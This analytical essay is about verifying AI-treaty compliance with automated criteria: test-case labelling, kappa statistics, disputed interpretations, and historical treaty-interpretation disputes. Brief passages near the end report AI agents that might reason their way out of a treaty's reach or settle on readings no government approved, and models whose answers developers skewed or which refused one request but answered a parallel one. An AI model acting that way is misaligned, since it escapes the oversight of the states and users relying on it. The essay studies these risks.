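The order matters because a party that knows the criterion will flag one of its own projects has a reason to label that project "permitted". The parties should also exchange labels simultaneously, so that neither can adjust its labels after seeing the other's. If they don't trust each other to do this, each can first publish a cryptographic fingerprint of its labels, which would expose any later change.

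Some labels may still be self-serving. To detect this, the parties can include a few cases twice, swapping the two countries the second time. A party that forbids its rival to do what it permits itself is reading the clause inconsistently. Each party can also have two teams label the cases separately. If a party's own teams disagree on 10 per cent of the cases, some of the disagreement between the parties is probably due to carelessness or honest doubt.

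Interoperable Europe's *Rules as Code* (2025) recommends that the officials responsible for a policy set the requirements for compliance tests and accept or reject the results, without having to write the tests. For a treaty, those officials should at least approve the labels, because each label records their government's interpretation of the clause.

### Two hundred cases about one clause

Suppose a treaty says, "No party shall train an AI system for attacks on another party's computer networks." This activity is dual-use because a model that learns to find security holes can help defenders as well as attackers. The numbers in this example are illustrative. The parties write 200 cases and label them as follows.

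| | B permits | B forbids | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A permits | 120 | 15 | 135 |
| A forbids | 25 | 40 | 65 |
| Total | 145 | 55 | 200 |

Both parties permit a model that repairs its owner's software and forbid one that would shut down the other's power grid. The 25 cases that only Party A forbids involve models that write working attack programs for security firms to test their clients' defences, because Party A does not accept a defensive purpose as an excuse. The 15 that only Party B forbids involve models that break into foreign networks to read files without damaging anything, because Party B counts spying as an attack.

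The parties agree on 160 of the 200 cases, or 80 per cent. But they would agree on many cases by chance even if they labelled them without reading them, especially if both usually chose "permitted". Cohen's kappa, which the psychologist Jacob Cohen introduced in 1960, corrects for this chance agreement.

A forbids 65 of 200 cases, a share of 0.325, and B forbids 55, a share of 0.275. If each kept its share but picked cases at random, they would both forbid a given case with probability 0.325 × 0.275 ≈ 0.089. They would both permit it with probability 0.675 × 0.725 ≈ 0.489. The agreement to expect from chance is the sum, about 0.579. Kappa is the agreement beyond chance, divided by the most that was possible:

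κ = (0.80 − 0.579) / (1 − 0.579) ≈ 0.53.

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Researchers often describe 0.53 as moderate. For a treaty, it suggests that much of the remaining work is on the clause rather than the code. A criterion that always returns "violation" or "no violation" must contradict one party in each of the 40 disputed cases, however well programmers write it.

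Kappa also depends on which cases the parties choose. Adding 200 obviously lawful cases would raise it to 0.61 without resolving any disputes. Kappa also doesn't show what the parties disagree about. If A alone had forbidden all 40 disputed cases, kappa would be 0.55, almost the same as in the example, but A would be the stricter party throughout. In the example, each party is stricter about something, which gives them more concessions to trade. The parties should therefore look at the whole table as well as kappa.

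### Running the criterion and sorting its errors

The criterion in this example flags a model if its training data contain more than a set amount of working attack code.

| Labels | Cases | Flagged as violations |
|---|---|---|
| Both permit | 120 | 6 |
| Both forbid | 40 | 36 |
| Only A forbids | 25 | 22 |
| Only B forbids | 15 | 3 |

On the agreed cases, the criterion wrongly flags 6 of the 120 permitted cases (5 per cent) and misses 4 of the 40 forbidden ones (10 per cent), so it is right in 150 of 160 cases (94 per cent). With only 40 forbidden cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from 3 to 24 per cent, and even that range assumes that the invented cases resemble real ones. A false alarm rate of 5 per cent would also be far too high for screening sites that are nearly all lawful.

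The causes of the ten errors matter more than their number. Suppose four of the six false alarms are virus filters trained on old viruses. The proxy is wrong for them because their training data contain attack code that they only learn to recognise. The other two are models with incomplete training records. The program treated the gaps as proof of guilt, which shifted the burden of proof to the developer. In all four misses, the developer had the model practise on simulated networks and used no attack code. A lower limit on attack code would not catch these models and would flag more virus filters.

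Labelling each step as well as the verdict makes the causes of errors easier to find. *Law And Order* (2026) does this for tax forms. It compares the program's value for each cell with the expected one, so that it can repair a faulty step without changing the correct ones. The treaty parties could record separately whether each case involves training, whether the training is for an attack, and whether the target is another party's network. This would also reveal correct verdicts that the program reached for the wrong reason.

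The revised criterion then needs to be tested on new cases, because a program that stored the 160 agreed answers would score 100 per cent on them and might fail on everything else. Published scenarios like those of the IRS carry some of this risk, because a developer can adjust the software until it passes. Private tests like the French ones avoid it, but outsiders can't check them. Rivals can get most of the advantages of both published and private tests if each seals a batch of cases and opens it only on the day of the test. Once the programmers have used a batch to revise the criterion again, the parties need a new batch.

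Software can help write the cases. *CUTECat* (2024) presents a tool that runs an encoded law on one case, records which conditions the case met, and then calculates a new case that would reverse one of those conditions. For real French and American laws, it generated hundreds of thousands of different cases in less than seven hours of processor time. The parties could label a sample of these, which would include many close to the program's own boundaries. But the tool works from the code, so if the program doesn't check whether a model only reads files, nothing would lead the tool to produce a case about spying.

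### Whose reading the criterion follows

The criterion flags 22 of the 25 cases that only reading A forbids and passes 12 of the 15 that only reading B forbids. It therefore agrees with reading A in 34 of the 40 disputed cases and with reading B in the other six.

This may have been unintentional. Tools that write attack programs usually learn from attack code, while spying tools may need little of it, so the choice of proxy favoured A. The criterion's strictness explains only part of the result. It flags 25 disputed cases, and a criterion that flagged 25 of them at random would agree with A in about 21 cases.

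The scores on agreed cases cannot show the bias, because they don't use the disputed cases. A rival criterion could give the same results on the 160 agreed cases but flag only 3 of the 25 cases that A alone forbids and 12 of the 15 that B alone forbids. It would follow B in 34 of the 40 disputes and still have the same 5 per cent false alarms and 10 per cent misses. There are 2⁴⁰ ways to decide the 40 disputed cases, about a trillion, and all of them produce the same scores. A tester could easily leave these cases out of the report, since they have no agreed answer to score against, and the two criteria would then look equally good.

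If each party separately tested the criterion against its own labels for all 200 cases, A would correctly measure the criterion's accuracy as 92 per cent and B would correctly measure it as 78 per cent.

Either verdict on a disputed case in effect adds a rule to the treaty that one party never accepted, because the criterion will return the same verdict for every other case with the same evidence. If it returns "violation" for a security firm's model that writes attacks, the new rule is that a defensive purpose is no excuse, which B never accepted. Returning "no violation" makes a defensive purpose a valid excuse, and A never agreed to that.

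A disputed case can still have a right answer. One party may have labelled it carelessly or in bad faith, and a court that applied the Vienna Convention might find for the other. The parties should therefore discuss disputed cases before treating them as open. Some disputes will turn out to be labelling mistakes. For the rest, a programmer who picks a verdict is deciding a question that the parties have left to each other or to a body they trust.

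Banks that report derivatives trades to regulators have faced a milder version of this problem. Each used to interpret the reporting rules for itself. Now a committee at ISDA, the derivatives industry's trade association, reviews and agrees on one reading of each set of rules, which ISDA publishes as open code (*DRR InfoHub*, 2023). A bank can run this code or use it to check its own. Before the launch, BNP Paribas used the code to send data to a trade repository's test system, according to ISDA (2022). This trial shows that the code works in practice but is weaker evidence that the committee reads the rules as the regulators do.

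ISDA has since added a tool, announced in March (ISDA, 2026), that searches the minutes of its working groups to show when and why they made each coding choice. Treaty parties would need a similar record for every disputed case. They would find agreement harder to reach than banks do, because banks share an interest in avoiding fines, while rival states may each gain from a different reading.

### When to return "undetermined"

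The criterion can avoid adding a rule by returning "undetermined" and referring the case to people, but it is hard to make it do this for the disputed cases and no others. The next table compares three versions of the criterion, again with invented figures.

| Version | Agreed cases referred | Wrong verdicts on agreed cases | Disputed cases the machine decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never refers | 0 of 160 | 10 | 40 of 40 |
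| Refers cases about defensive tools or spying | 12 of 160 | 7 | 6 of 40 |
| Refers any case that involves attack code or foreign networks | 90 of 160 | 1 | 0 of 40 |

The strictest version makes only one mistake, but it leaves people to decide 130 of the 200 cases, so the inspector is nearly useless. The version that never refers a case looks decisive, but it makes 40 choices that its results don't show. The one in between seems best, although the parties should still review the six disputed cases it decides. Referring more cases can lower a criterion's error rate, so a test report should always include the other two columns as well.

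The parties will have written many of the test cases to be hard, so the share of cases referred in a test is a poor guide to the share that will be referred in use. They can estimate the real workload by running the criterion on ordinary records.

An undetermined result can also favour one side. If the security firm may keep training while a panel considers its case, B's reading applies in practice until the panel decides, and if the firm has to stop, A's does. Before they start using the criterion, the parties should agree on what happens during a review. They should also expect some operators to make their conduct unclear on purpose if referral means delay.

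The parties should separately test how the program handles missing evidence. They can take a case that both agree is permitted, delete one essential record and run it again. The result should change from "no violation" to "undetermined". If it changes to "violation", the program has put the burden of proof on the operator, as Robodebt and MiDAS put it on benefit claimants, and the parties should check whether they agreed to that.

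### Rewording and translation

Some tests need no labels. A tester changes something that should make no difference, such as the order of the evidence or the name of the country, and checks that the verdict stays the same. Programmers call this metamorphic testing, and researchers have applied it to tax software. For a language model, the tester can also paraphrase the case. If each of five paraphrases has a 1 per cent chance of changing the verdict, independently of the others, the verdict will change at least once in about 10 of the 200 cases.

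A criterion that returned "no violation" for everything would pass all of these tests, so the tester also has to change facts that should affect the verdict. For example, changing the target from the developer's own network to the other party's should usually change the verdict. If the criterion is ordinary code, someone has to turn the description into the entries that the code uses, so the tester should reword the description and check whether that person makes the same entries.

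For a treaty with two authentic languages, testers need to run each case in both languages against the clause in both languages, which gives four combinations. If the verdict changes with the language of the case, the cause is probably the translation of the evidence or the model's command of the language, which engineers can work on. If it changes with the language of the clause, the two texts may differ in meaning, and lawyers have to reconcile them under Article 33 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties. Until they do, the criterion should return "undetermined".

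Translating a clause into the other language and back is a poor substitute. Someone who translated the French text of Resolution 242 into English might well write "from occupied territories", and the two versions would seem to match.

### Trial inspections

Labelled cases are tidier than real evidence, so the parties also need to rehearse with real sites and records. States did this before they finished the Chemical Weapons Convention. In *Implementation of a Treaty Banning Chemical Weapons*, Ross, Sams and Wright (1991) analysed more than 40 national trial inspections of military and civilian sites. Each trial involved only citizens of the country running it. Ross and colleagues expected that an international team would need more detailed procedures, as well as translators. A trial within one country also can't reveal disagreements between countries, just as A, working alone, could not have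 found the 40 disputed cases. The United States and the Soviet Union did visit each other's sites under a separate agreement, and Soviet delegations saw seven American sites in a year.

Britain learned a lot from six practice inspections of its own, according to its technical adviser Graham Cooper (1990, in *Inspections on Request*). In the early ones, inspectors had to argue repeatedly for access, and if they finally got into a building and found it empty, they tended to become more suspicious. The hosts were protecting unrelated secrets, so a criterion that counted reluctance as a sign of guilt would have led to the same mistake.

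The British then tried letting the inspectors choose where to go. At a site that made parts for nuclear weapons, the hosts divided one building into about 40 zones and offered access to any 20 per cent of them. Inspectors who saw eight of the 40 would have had only a 20 per cent chance of finding chemical weapons if one zone held them, and about an 86 per cent chance if eight zones did. Cooper therefore goes too far in arguing that the free choice practically ruled out chemical weapons in any zone because the hosts could not have predicted which zones the inspectors would pick.

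Britain had no chemical weapons to hide, so its trials could show when inspectors were needlessly suspicious but not how often they would miss a violation. A trial of an automated inspector should therefore include planted violations. Each party could secretly add fake records of forbidden training to a data centre's logs and count how many the inspector found.

The trial can start small. In 1989 an expert group of the Conference on Disarmament, the negotiating body in Geneva, planned a test in which many countries would exchange seismic data. They would do this only one day a week for the first seven weeks, then build up to full operation. An automated inspector could start the same way, with people checking its results and no one making accusations based on them.

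### Testing again after a change

A criterion that passes every test can become wrong when the rule changes. The IRS issued one set of scenarios for 2024 and another for 2025, and the French tests also change with the tax year. When parties amend a treaty, they should mark which of the old cases ought to have a different result before updating the program. Suppose they exempt licensed security firms from the clause on network attacks, which should change 18 of the 200 results. If 25 results change, the update has probably broken something, and if none change, nobody has updated the program. One case marked this way would have caught the error in the Australian system, which kept cancelling benefits automatically after Parliament had let officials decide whether to cancel them.

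Conduct from before a rule was amended needs its own test cases, because the program still has to check it against the old rule. The hardest cases span the change, such as a training run that starts before an amendment takes effect and finishes afterwards. The treaty should specify which version applies to these cases, and the programmers will need at least one test for each outcome it specifies.

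The parties should finish these tests before the new rule applies. Ontario's securities regulator is working with ISDA to code its revised reporting rules in time for users to start testing in April 2027. In South Africa, the company licensed to collect derivatives reports plans to publish the rules as code before reporting begins.

Changes in the facts are easier to overlook because they happen without an amendment. Developers may adopt a new training method, or the company behind a language model may replace it with a newer version, which calls for a full retest even if the instructions stay the same. To catch other changes, the parties can write new cases every six months and relabel some of the old ones without looking at their earlier answers. If both now forbid something they used to permit, their agreed reading has probably changed, as the meaning of "comercio" did, and the criterion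 has to change too. If only one party has changed its answer, the case is now disputed.

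## Who has the last word on what the criteria mean

However well the parties test their criteria, disputed cases will keep arising after the inspector starts work, and someone has to decide what the clause means in each case. If the parties leave this to the inspector, a critic can object that the inspector is now writing part of their agreement.

1. The text leaves some cases open.
2. The inspector has to decide those cases.
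3. Its decisions have effect.
4. The parties did not consent to those decisions.
5. The inspector therefore makes rules for the parties.

In his 1717 sermon *The Nature of the Kingdom, or Church, of Christ*, Benjamin Hoadly, the Bishop of Bangor, argued that whoever has "an absolute Authority to interpret" a law is its real lawgiver, not the person who first wrote or spoke it. He was attacking churchmen who claimed the power to decide what Christ's laws required, but legal writers have since applied his remark to courts.

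In a less often quoted passage that follows, Hoadly says that legislators in ordinary societies may have to leave some interpretation to others. This does no harm, because the legislators can see what happens and take the interpretation back. But Christ does not step in to correct his interpreters, Hoadly argues, so in religion they become the lawgivers. Applied to a treaty, Hoadly's test is whether the parties can see how the inspector reads a clause and can overrule that reading. This is hard to see when the inspector reports only verdicts, and rivalry between the parties makes it hard for them to overrule the inspector.

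### Whether the argument works

The American legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin would have denied that the text leaves many cases open. He argued that even a hard case usually has a right answer, which a judge can find by asking which principles best justify the law as a whole. His view is more plausible within one legal system than between rival states, which share fewer principles and sometimes leave a term open on purpose. Still, the Vienna Convention's rules of interpretation settle many cases that look open on the wording alone.

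Hart, who discusses Hoadly's remark in *The Concept of Law*, thought that having the last word doesn't make someone free to say anything. He compared a final court to the scorer in a game. Nobody can overturn the scorer's rulings, but the scorer is still trying to apply a rule, and the players can tell when a ruling is wrong. If the scorer usually ignored the rule, they would be playing a different game, in which a goal is whatever the scorer calls a goal. Hart's reply assumes that the players can watch the game. A state that receives only verdicts can't easily tell whether whoever issues them is applying the agreed rule or replacing it with their own judgment.

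An inspector can return "undetermined" instead of deciding cases that the criteria leave open, but it first has to recognise that they are open. Whatever rule applies until someone decides such a case will still favour one party's reading.

Findings have less effect if the inspector only advises and each government decides how to respond. But a government will struggle to ignore advice that it has no other way to check. A machine's findings also affect more cases than an arbitrator's, because the machine applies the same interpretation of a rule to every similar case.

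The best reply to the argument is that the parties did consent, by choosing the interpreter. Two states that send a border dispute to an arbitrator agree in advance to accept the ruling, even if they lose. By the same reasoning, states that agree on an inspector accept its later interpretations of the rules.

How much this consent covers depends on what the parties knew when they gave it. They can learn a good deal about the readings they are accepting by running hundreds of test cases on a frozen model, but much less if the developer will replace that model next spring. Consent also counts for more if they can withdraw it, which relates to Hoadly's point about legislators.

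Rivals would find it harder to overrule an interpretation than Hoadly supposed. Suppose a treaty covers "large" data centres without giving a number. Party A wants the rule to start at 10 megawatts and Party B at 20, and each prefers a limit closer to its own. The inspector settles on 12. Both parties must agree to overrule the inspector, but a higher limit would be worse for A and a lower one worse for B, so 12 stands. The same is true of any other number from 10 to 20. Both parties would want a change only if the inspector chose a number outside that range, such as 25.

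In general, if the parties' preferred readings are a and b, they will not overrule any reading that lies between them. The inspector's freedom is therefore

|a − b|,

the size of their disagreement. Hoadly had in mind a single legislature, for which the gap is zero. Choosing an inspector amounts to consenting to its choices only if the parties understood that they were handing over the whole range.

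### The Jaworzina frontier

In a dispute over a mountain border, the Permanent Court of International Justice, the League of Nations' court, considered whose interpretation was binding. Its *Jaworzina Avis consultatif* (1923) recounts that in July 1920 Poland and Czechoslovakia agreed to let the main Allied powers divide three disputed territories. The Conference of Ambassadors, which acted for those powers, drew a line on 28 July. Poland considered the line through one territory, Spisz, unjust and argued that the Conference could still change it, while Czechoslovakia argued that the matter was closed. A letter from the Conference in November 1922 did not settle the argument, and the question eventually went to the Court.

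The Court found that the 1920 decision was final, apart from adjustments the decision itself allowed. It also stated the general principle that only a person or body with the power to change or cancel a rule can give an authoritative interpretation of it. The Conference had written the decision, but it had acted much like an arbitrator, with authority from the two governments, and a body in that position needed a special agreement before it could interpret its own award. According to *Polish-Czechoslovakian Frontier* (1933), a published report of the case, the Court rejected referring the question back to those who wrote the document.

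Only the parties to a treaty, acting together, can change it, so only they can settle its meaning. The engineers who wrote a criterion can explain what they meant, but their explanation does not bind the parties. Neither does the reading of an inspector or of one party acting alone. This principle does not resolve disagreements between the parties.

### The broad reading of the ABM Treaty

The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972 restricted American and Soviet defences against long-range missiles. Article V banned developing, testing or deploying ABM systems based in space, in the air or at sea. Article II defined an ABM system as one for countering such missiles in flight, "currently consisting of" interceptor missiles, launchers and radars. In 1983 President Reagan began the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), which explored weapons such as lasers in orbit. Whether Article V banned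 developing and testing these weapons depended on whether the definition covered them.

Encodings of the two main readings differ by one condition:

narrow: ABM(x) = counters(x)
broad: ABM(x) = counters(x) ∧ components1972(x)

Here counters(x) means that x is a system for countering long-range missiles, and components1972(x) means that x consists of the three components on the list. If a country tests a laser in orbit, the narrow encoding returns "violation" and the broad one returns "no violation".

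Supporters of the broad reading relied on a statement attached to the treaty, in which the parties promised to discuss limits on any future systems based on "other physical principles". If Article V already banned such systems, they argued, there was little left to discuss. Defenders of the narrow reading answered that the statement was about fixed, land-based lasers and similar weapons, which Article V did not cover.

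On 6 October 1985 Reagan's national security adviser, Robert McFarlane, announced the broad reading in a television interview. The Soviet government objected. Many European members of NATO also objected, as did Gerard Smith, the treaty's chief American negotiator, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Split at Talks Reflects Dispute Over Meaning of 1972 ABM Pact*. Later that month Secretary of State George Shultz announced that the United States considered the broad reading fully justified but would keep to the narrow one.

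The State Department's legal adviser, Abraham Sofaer, defended the broad reading using the treaty's text and negotiating record. But the Los Angeles Times' *Congress Gets Legal Study of ABM Treaty* reported in 1987 that Nixon administration officials had implied the narrow reading to the Senate before it approved the treaty, and that both countries had followed that reading for 15 years. Under the Vienna Convention, such long practice by both parties is good evidence that they agreed on a reading. Supporters of the broad reading doubted that Moscow had ever accepted the narrow one. In *ABM Treaty Interpretation*, minority staff of the Senate Foreign Relations Committee claimed that the Soviet Union had always thought itself free to develop and test the disputed systems and was pressing the narrow reading only on the Americans.

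The administration did not need the broad reading at the time. An internal paper in the State Department's historical documents concluded that the traditional reading would permit all of SDI's planned five-year, 26-billion-dollar research programme.

The Senate's objection partly concerned its own role, because the US Constitution requires its consent to treaties. An opinion article in the Los Angeles Times (1986) warned that if presidents could later adopt any convenient reading, they would tell the Senate whatever it wanted to hear. Reagan claimed the right to change an interpretation on his own, though he promised to consult Congress first. In September 1987 the Senate voted 58 to 38 to ban spending on tests that the existing reading prohibited, according to Northern Star's *Report opposes treaty reinterpretation to allow for expanded ‘Star Wars’ testing*. The next year, the Senate approved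 the INF Treaty on the condition that the United States keep to the reading the president and Senate had shared at ratification. The Clinton administration formally returned to the narrow reading of the ABM Treaty in 1993.

Under the Jaworzina principle, neither Reagan nor the Senate could settle the treaty's meaning without Soviet agreement. The Senate could only refuse funding. If the two countries had adopted a shared encoding in 1972, the White House would have had to ask Moscow to change it, which is an advantage of agreeing on criteria in advance. But the encoders would first have had to notice that the word "currently" could be read in more than one way.

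The two sides did later write criteria for another part of the treaty. That part allowed defences against shorter-range missiles, provided that neither side gave them the ability to stop long-range ones, but it had no test for telling permitted defences from prohibited ones. After nearly four years of talks, the two sides signed agreements in September 1997 that set numerical limits. A defence with interceptors no faster than 3 km a second was lawful if its owner did not test it against targets that flew faster than 5 km a second or further than 3,500 km.

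These numbers never took effect. The Clinton administration intended to send the agreements to the Senate as amendments once Russia's parliament had approved the START II treaty, as *Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty Demarcation* explains. The administration argued that a related agreement, which named Russia and three other former Soviet republics as the Soviet Union's successors under the ABM Treaty, was not an amendment and did not need the Senate's consent. The Senate disagreed and made the administration promise to submit it. Russia's parliament approved START II in 2000, but Clinton never sent the agreements to the Senate, and the United States left the ABM Treaty in 2002.

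### The WTO's Appellate Body

At the World Trade Organization (WTO), the United States accused the interpreter of changing the agreements, whereas in the ABM dispute a party had changed its own reading. The interpreter was the Appellate Body, a group of seven judges established in 1995 to hear appeals in trade disputes. The WTO's rules forbade it to add to members' obligations and allowed only the members to adopt official interpretations, by a three-quarters majority. The members never did so, and in practice the judges' reports became the main guide to what the agreements meant.

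The most bitter dispute was about a calculation. A country may impose extra duties on goods that a foreign firm "dumps", meaning that it sells them abroad for less than at home. Suppose a firm charges 100 dollars at home and makes two export sales, one at 80 dollars and one at 120. The differences from the home price are 20 and −20, which cancel out, so on average the firm is not dumping. The US Commerce Department treated negative differences as zero, a method known as zeroing, which gives a dumping margin of

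(20 + 0) / (80 + 120) = 10%.

In code, the dispute was about whether to add up the differences d or max(0, d).

The WTO's agreement on dumping required a "fair comparison" of prices but did not mention zeroing. It also required judges to accept a government's reading if it was one of several permissible ones. The Appellate Body repeatedly ruled against zeroing, holding that the American reading was not permissible. The United States replied that the negotiators had never agreed to ban the method, so the judges had added an obligation. Many exporting countries thought the judges had simply applied the text.

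The United States could not block a ruling, because a ruling took effect unless all the members, including the winner, agreed to reject it. It also had far too little support for an official interpretation in its favour. But appointing a judge required a consensus, which any member could prevent, and from 2017 the United States blocked every appointment. An appeal needed three judges. By mid-December 2019 only one remained, and that judge's term ended in November 2020. A government that loses a case can now stop the ruling from taking effect by appealing, because there are no judges to hear the appeal.

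The United States had consented to the Appellate Body when it joined the WTO, but on the condition that the judges added nothing to the agreed rules. Whether a ruling had added something was a question of interpretation, so the judges had the last word on that too, and a limit on an interpreter's powers is weak if only the interpreter applies it.

An automated inspector could break down in the same way. A party that cannot correct an interpretation of the criteria may still be able to withhold the chips, access or software updates that the inspector needs, and will probably do so eventually. Correcting an interpretation should therefore be easier than stopping the inspector.

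### NAFTA's binding notes

Canada, Mexico and the United States kept a stronger means of correction in the North American Free Trade Agreement (NAFTA). Foreign investors could bring claims against the three governments before arbitration tribunals, but the countries' trade ministers, meeting as the Free Trade Commission, could issue interpretations that bound the tribunals.

Article 1105 required governments to give investors treatment in accordance with international law, "including fair and equitable treatment". Some tribunals read this broadly. In April 2001 the arbitrators in *Pope & Talbot v. Canada* held that governments owed investors fairness on top of whatever international law required. On 31 July the Commission rejected this view in notes of interpretation. It said that the article guaranteed only the minimum treatment that customary international law gives foreigners, and that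 the words about fairness added nothing to that minimum.

The *Pope & Talbot* arbitrators had already ruled against Canada but still had to set the damages. In 2002 they wrote that the notes looked more like an amendment than an interpretation, but they did not base their decision on this. They found that Canada's treatment of the company broke the article even as the notes defined it, and awarded the company less than half a million US dollars. In *ADF v. United States* (2003), another tribunal accepted the notes, reasoning that nobody could know better what the parties meant than the parties themselves. Later tribunals mostly accepted them too.

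However, the notes replaced one open standard with another, because lawyers disagreed about what the customary minimum was. Arbitrators therefore still decided what the standard required, even though the governments had chosen it. A 1926 decision about Mexico's investigation of an American's murder had condemned only outrageous treatment. The tribunal in *Mondev v. United States* (2002) held that the law had developed since then. In 2009 the *Glamis Gold* tribunal returned to something close to the 1926 test, and a year later the *Merrill & Ring* tribunal described much wider protection.

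Investors also had reason to complain that the defendant governments had changed the rule while claims were under way. An arms treaty between two states has no such outside claimants, and each state would have to agree to any note that affected it. Binding notes may therefore suit an automated inspector better than they suited NAFTA. Each note should still specify whether it applies to past conduct.

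### AI agents that interpret a treaty for themselves

*Treaty-Following AI*, by Maas and Olasunkanmi, considers AI agents that would interpret a treaty in order to obey it. These agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision, would follow their government's instructions except where an action would break a designated treaty. An agent's reading of the treaty would not bind anyone else, but it would in practice be final for any action that no person reviews.

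The agents could apply the Vienna Convention's ordinary rules, which do not restrict who may interpret a treaty. Maas and Olasunkanmi foresee several difficulties. The negotiating records may be hard to find, and a government could flood the internet with false accounts of how states apply the treaty. They cite a pro-Russian network that published as many as 10,000 articles a day, probably to influence language models. Agents could resist this by relying only on authenticated records. A harder problem is that where several readings are defensible, each government will probably want its agents to prefer the one that favours it, as its lawyers do, and the two sides' agents would then act on different readings.

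Because treaties bind states, an agent might even conclude that the treaty does not apply to it, on the grounds that it is neither a state nor legally part of one. Maas and Olasunkanmi suggest closing this loophole with a provision that expressly covers the agents.

Maas and Olasunkanmi also consider a treaty with its own rules of interpretation and its own tribunal. The states could define terms such as "self-replication" that have no settled meaning in international law. The tribunal would rule on both real incidents and hypothetical cases, and AI agents would reason from its decisions. This would tie the agents' interpretations to a human authority and let the parties get binding answers to difficult cases before an agent encounters them, which ordinary testing does not provide. Maas and Olasunkanmi acknowledge that states could withdraw if the tribunal drifted too far from what they want,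 and they treat the fate of the WTO's Appellate Body as a warning.

They also make the riskier suggestion that a treaty could direct each agent to interpret it partly by the practice of other treaty-following agents. The agents' readings would then converge and become harder for outsiders to manipulate. But the Vienna Convention gives weight to practice because practice can show what states have agreed. Each agent might make hundreds of thousands of decisions a year, and if the agents all followed one another, a reading could become established practice without any government having considered it.

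### The company behind the model

A model's developer also influences how the model interprets a treaty. *Judges Shouldn’t Rely on AI for the Ordinary Meaning of Text* (Curl, Henderson and colleagues, 2025) argues that judges who ask a model what words mean give its developer a hidden influence over their decisions. Gur-Arieh and colleagues list this shift of power from accountable officials to model designers among the risks of ambiguity collapse.

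Developers sometimes influence a model's answers deliberately. Users discovered that xAI had told Grok 3 to ignore sources that accused Elon Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. The company blamed an employee and removed the instruction. When Curl and colleagues asked OpenAI's o3-mini for legislation that could inspire a law aimed at companies like OpenAI, it refused, but it answered a similar question about Anthropic. That could have been an accident, and outsiders had no good way to find out. Developers also change a model's language unintentionally. ChatGPT's frequent use of "delve" apparently came from Nigerian and Kenyan workers who helped train it, because the word is more common in formal English in those countries.

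Curl and colleagues accept that models can help judges find historical sources, but they argue that models differ from the clerks and dictionaries judges already rely on. A judge chooses and employs a clerk, whereas a company can alter its model at any time. A dictionary defines a word, but the judge still has to apply it to the facts.

Treaty parties can meet part of this objection better than a judge can. They can freeze a copy of an open model and check that both sides run the same version, so the developer can't later change how it interprets the criteria. The frozen model would still reflect the choices the developer made in training. The United States and China would each have reason to distrust a model from the other's companies. They could run one model from each country and decide for themselves any case where the models disagree, but they would still miss any bias the two models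 share.

### Five arrangements and how they fail

Parties who want to keep the last word can choose among several arrangements or combine them.

| Arrangement | Who has the last word | What applies while the parties disagree |
|---|---|---|
| Criteria ratified as an annex | The parties, by amending the annex | The existing criteria |
| Joint commission | The commission, usually by consensus | The inspector's current reading |
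| Binding notes | The parties together | The inspector's current reading |
| Referral of undetermined cases | The panel that receives them | An interim rule, if the parties agreed on one |
| Treaty text prevails over the encoding | Whoever has authority to interpret the text | The encoding, until someone challenges it successfully |

Ratifying the criteria is the most direct answer to the delegation argument, because the parties then accept the test as well as the clause. But ratification also gives programming mistakes the force of law. The Vienna Convention's procedure for correcting errors in a treaty requires the parties to agree that there is an error.

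An annex may also change too slowly. *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?* (Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, 2026) estimates that AI capabilities change on cycles of 6 to 24 months, so inspection procedures would need continuous revision. The ABM Treaty's speed limits took nearly four years to negotiate, or two to eight such cycles. The Chemical Weapons Convention has a faster route for technical changes that no member opposes. Members accept these changes automatically if nobody objects within 90 days of a recommendation by the executive council.

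Joint commissions can meet often and in private, so governments can give way without embarrassment. But they fail when the parties deadlock, as happened in the INF Treaty's commission over armed drones. When a commission needs consensus, a party that likes the current reading can keep it by doing nothing. Binding notes have the same weakness. Even when governments agree, they may present an amendment as an interpretation to avoid asking their legislatures to approve it. Many in Congress suspected that the agreement on the Soviet Union's successors was such an amendment.

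Referral fails if the machine does not recognise that a case is open, or if it sends the panel more cases than people can decide. The panel may also drift from what the parties want. A neutral panel would probably be unusual between two rivals. *Who Watches?* (Chennery, Rakhmatulla and colleagues, 2026) analysed 99 verification mechanisms in arms control agreements, and in 58 of the 61 bilateral ones the parties inspected each other. Institutions accounted for 21 per cent of all the mechanisms but for 9 of the 13 that dealt with challenges. States may want a neutral body most when one of them makes an accusation, though 13 cases are too few to be sure. Andersson Sundén and colleagues recommend a purpose-built inspectorate for an AI treaty with many members.

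Parties should probably always agree that the treaty's text prevails over the encoding, since otherwise a bug could become the rule. But this protects them only if someone notices the difference and has somewhere to take the complaint. Australia's Social Security Act always took precedence over the Robodebt software, yet the unlawful income averaging continued for years. The parties would also need to agree on who interprets the text.

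Another option is to have each new reading of an open term lapse after six months unless both parties confirm it. In the data-centre example, the inspector's limit of 12 megawatts survived because changing it took both parties. If readings lapsed, the inspector could no longer impose a number between 10 and 20 indefinitely, but a party that wanted to keep building could refuse to confirm any limit. The parties would therefore have to agree before signing on what operators may do after a reading lapses. If operators may keep building, the party that wants to build loses nothing by refusing, but if they have to stop, the other party can halt construction by withholding its consent.
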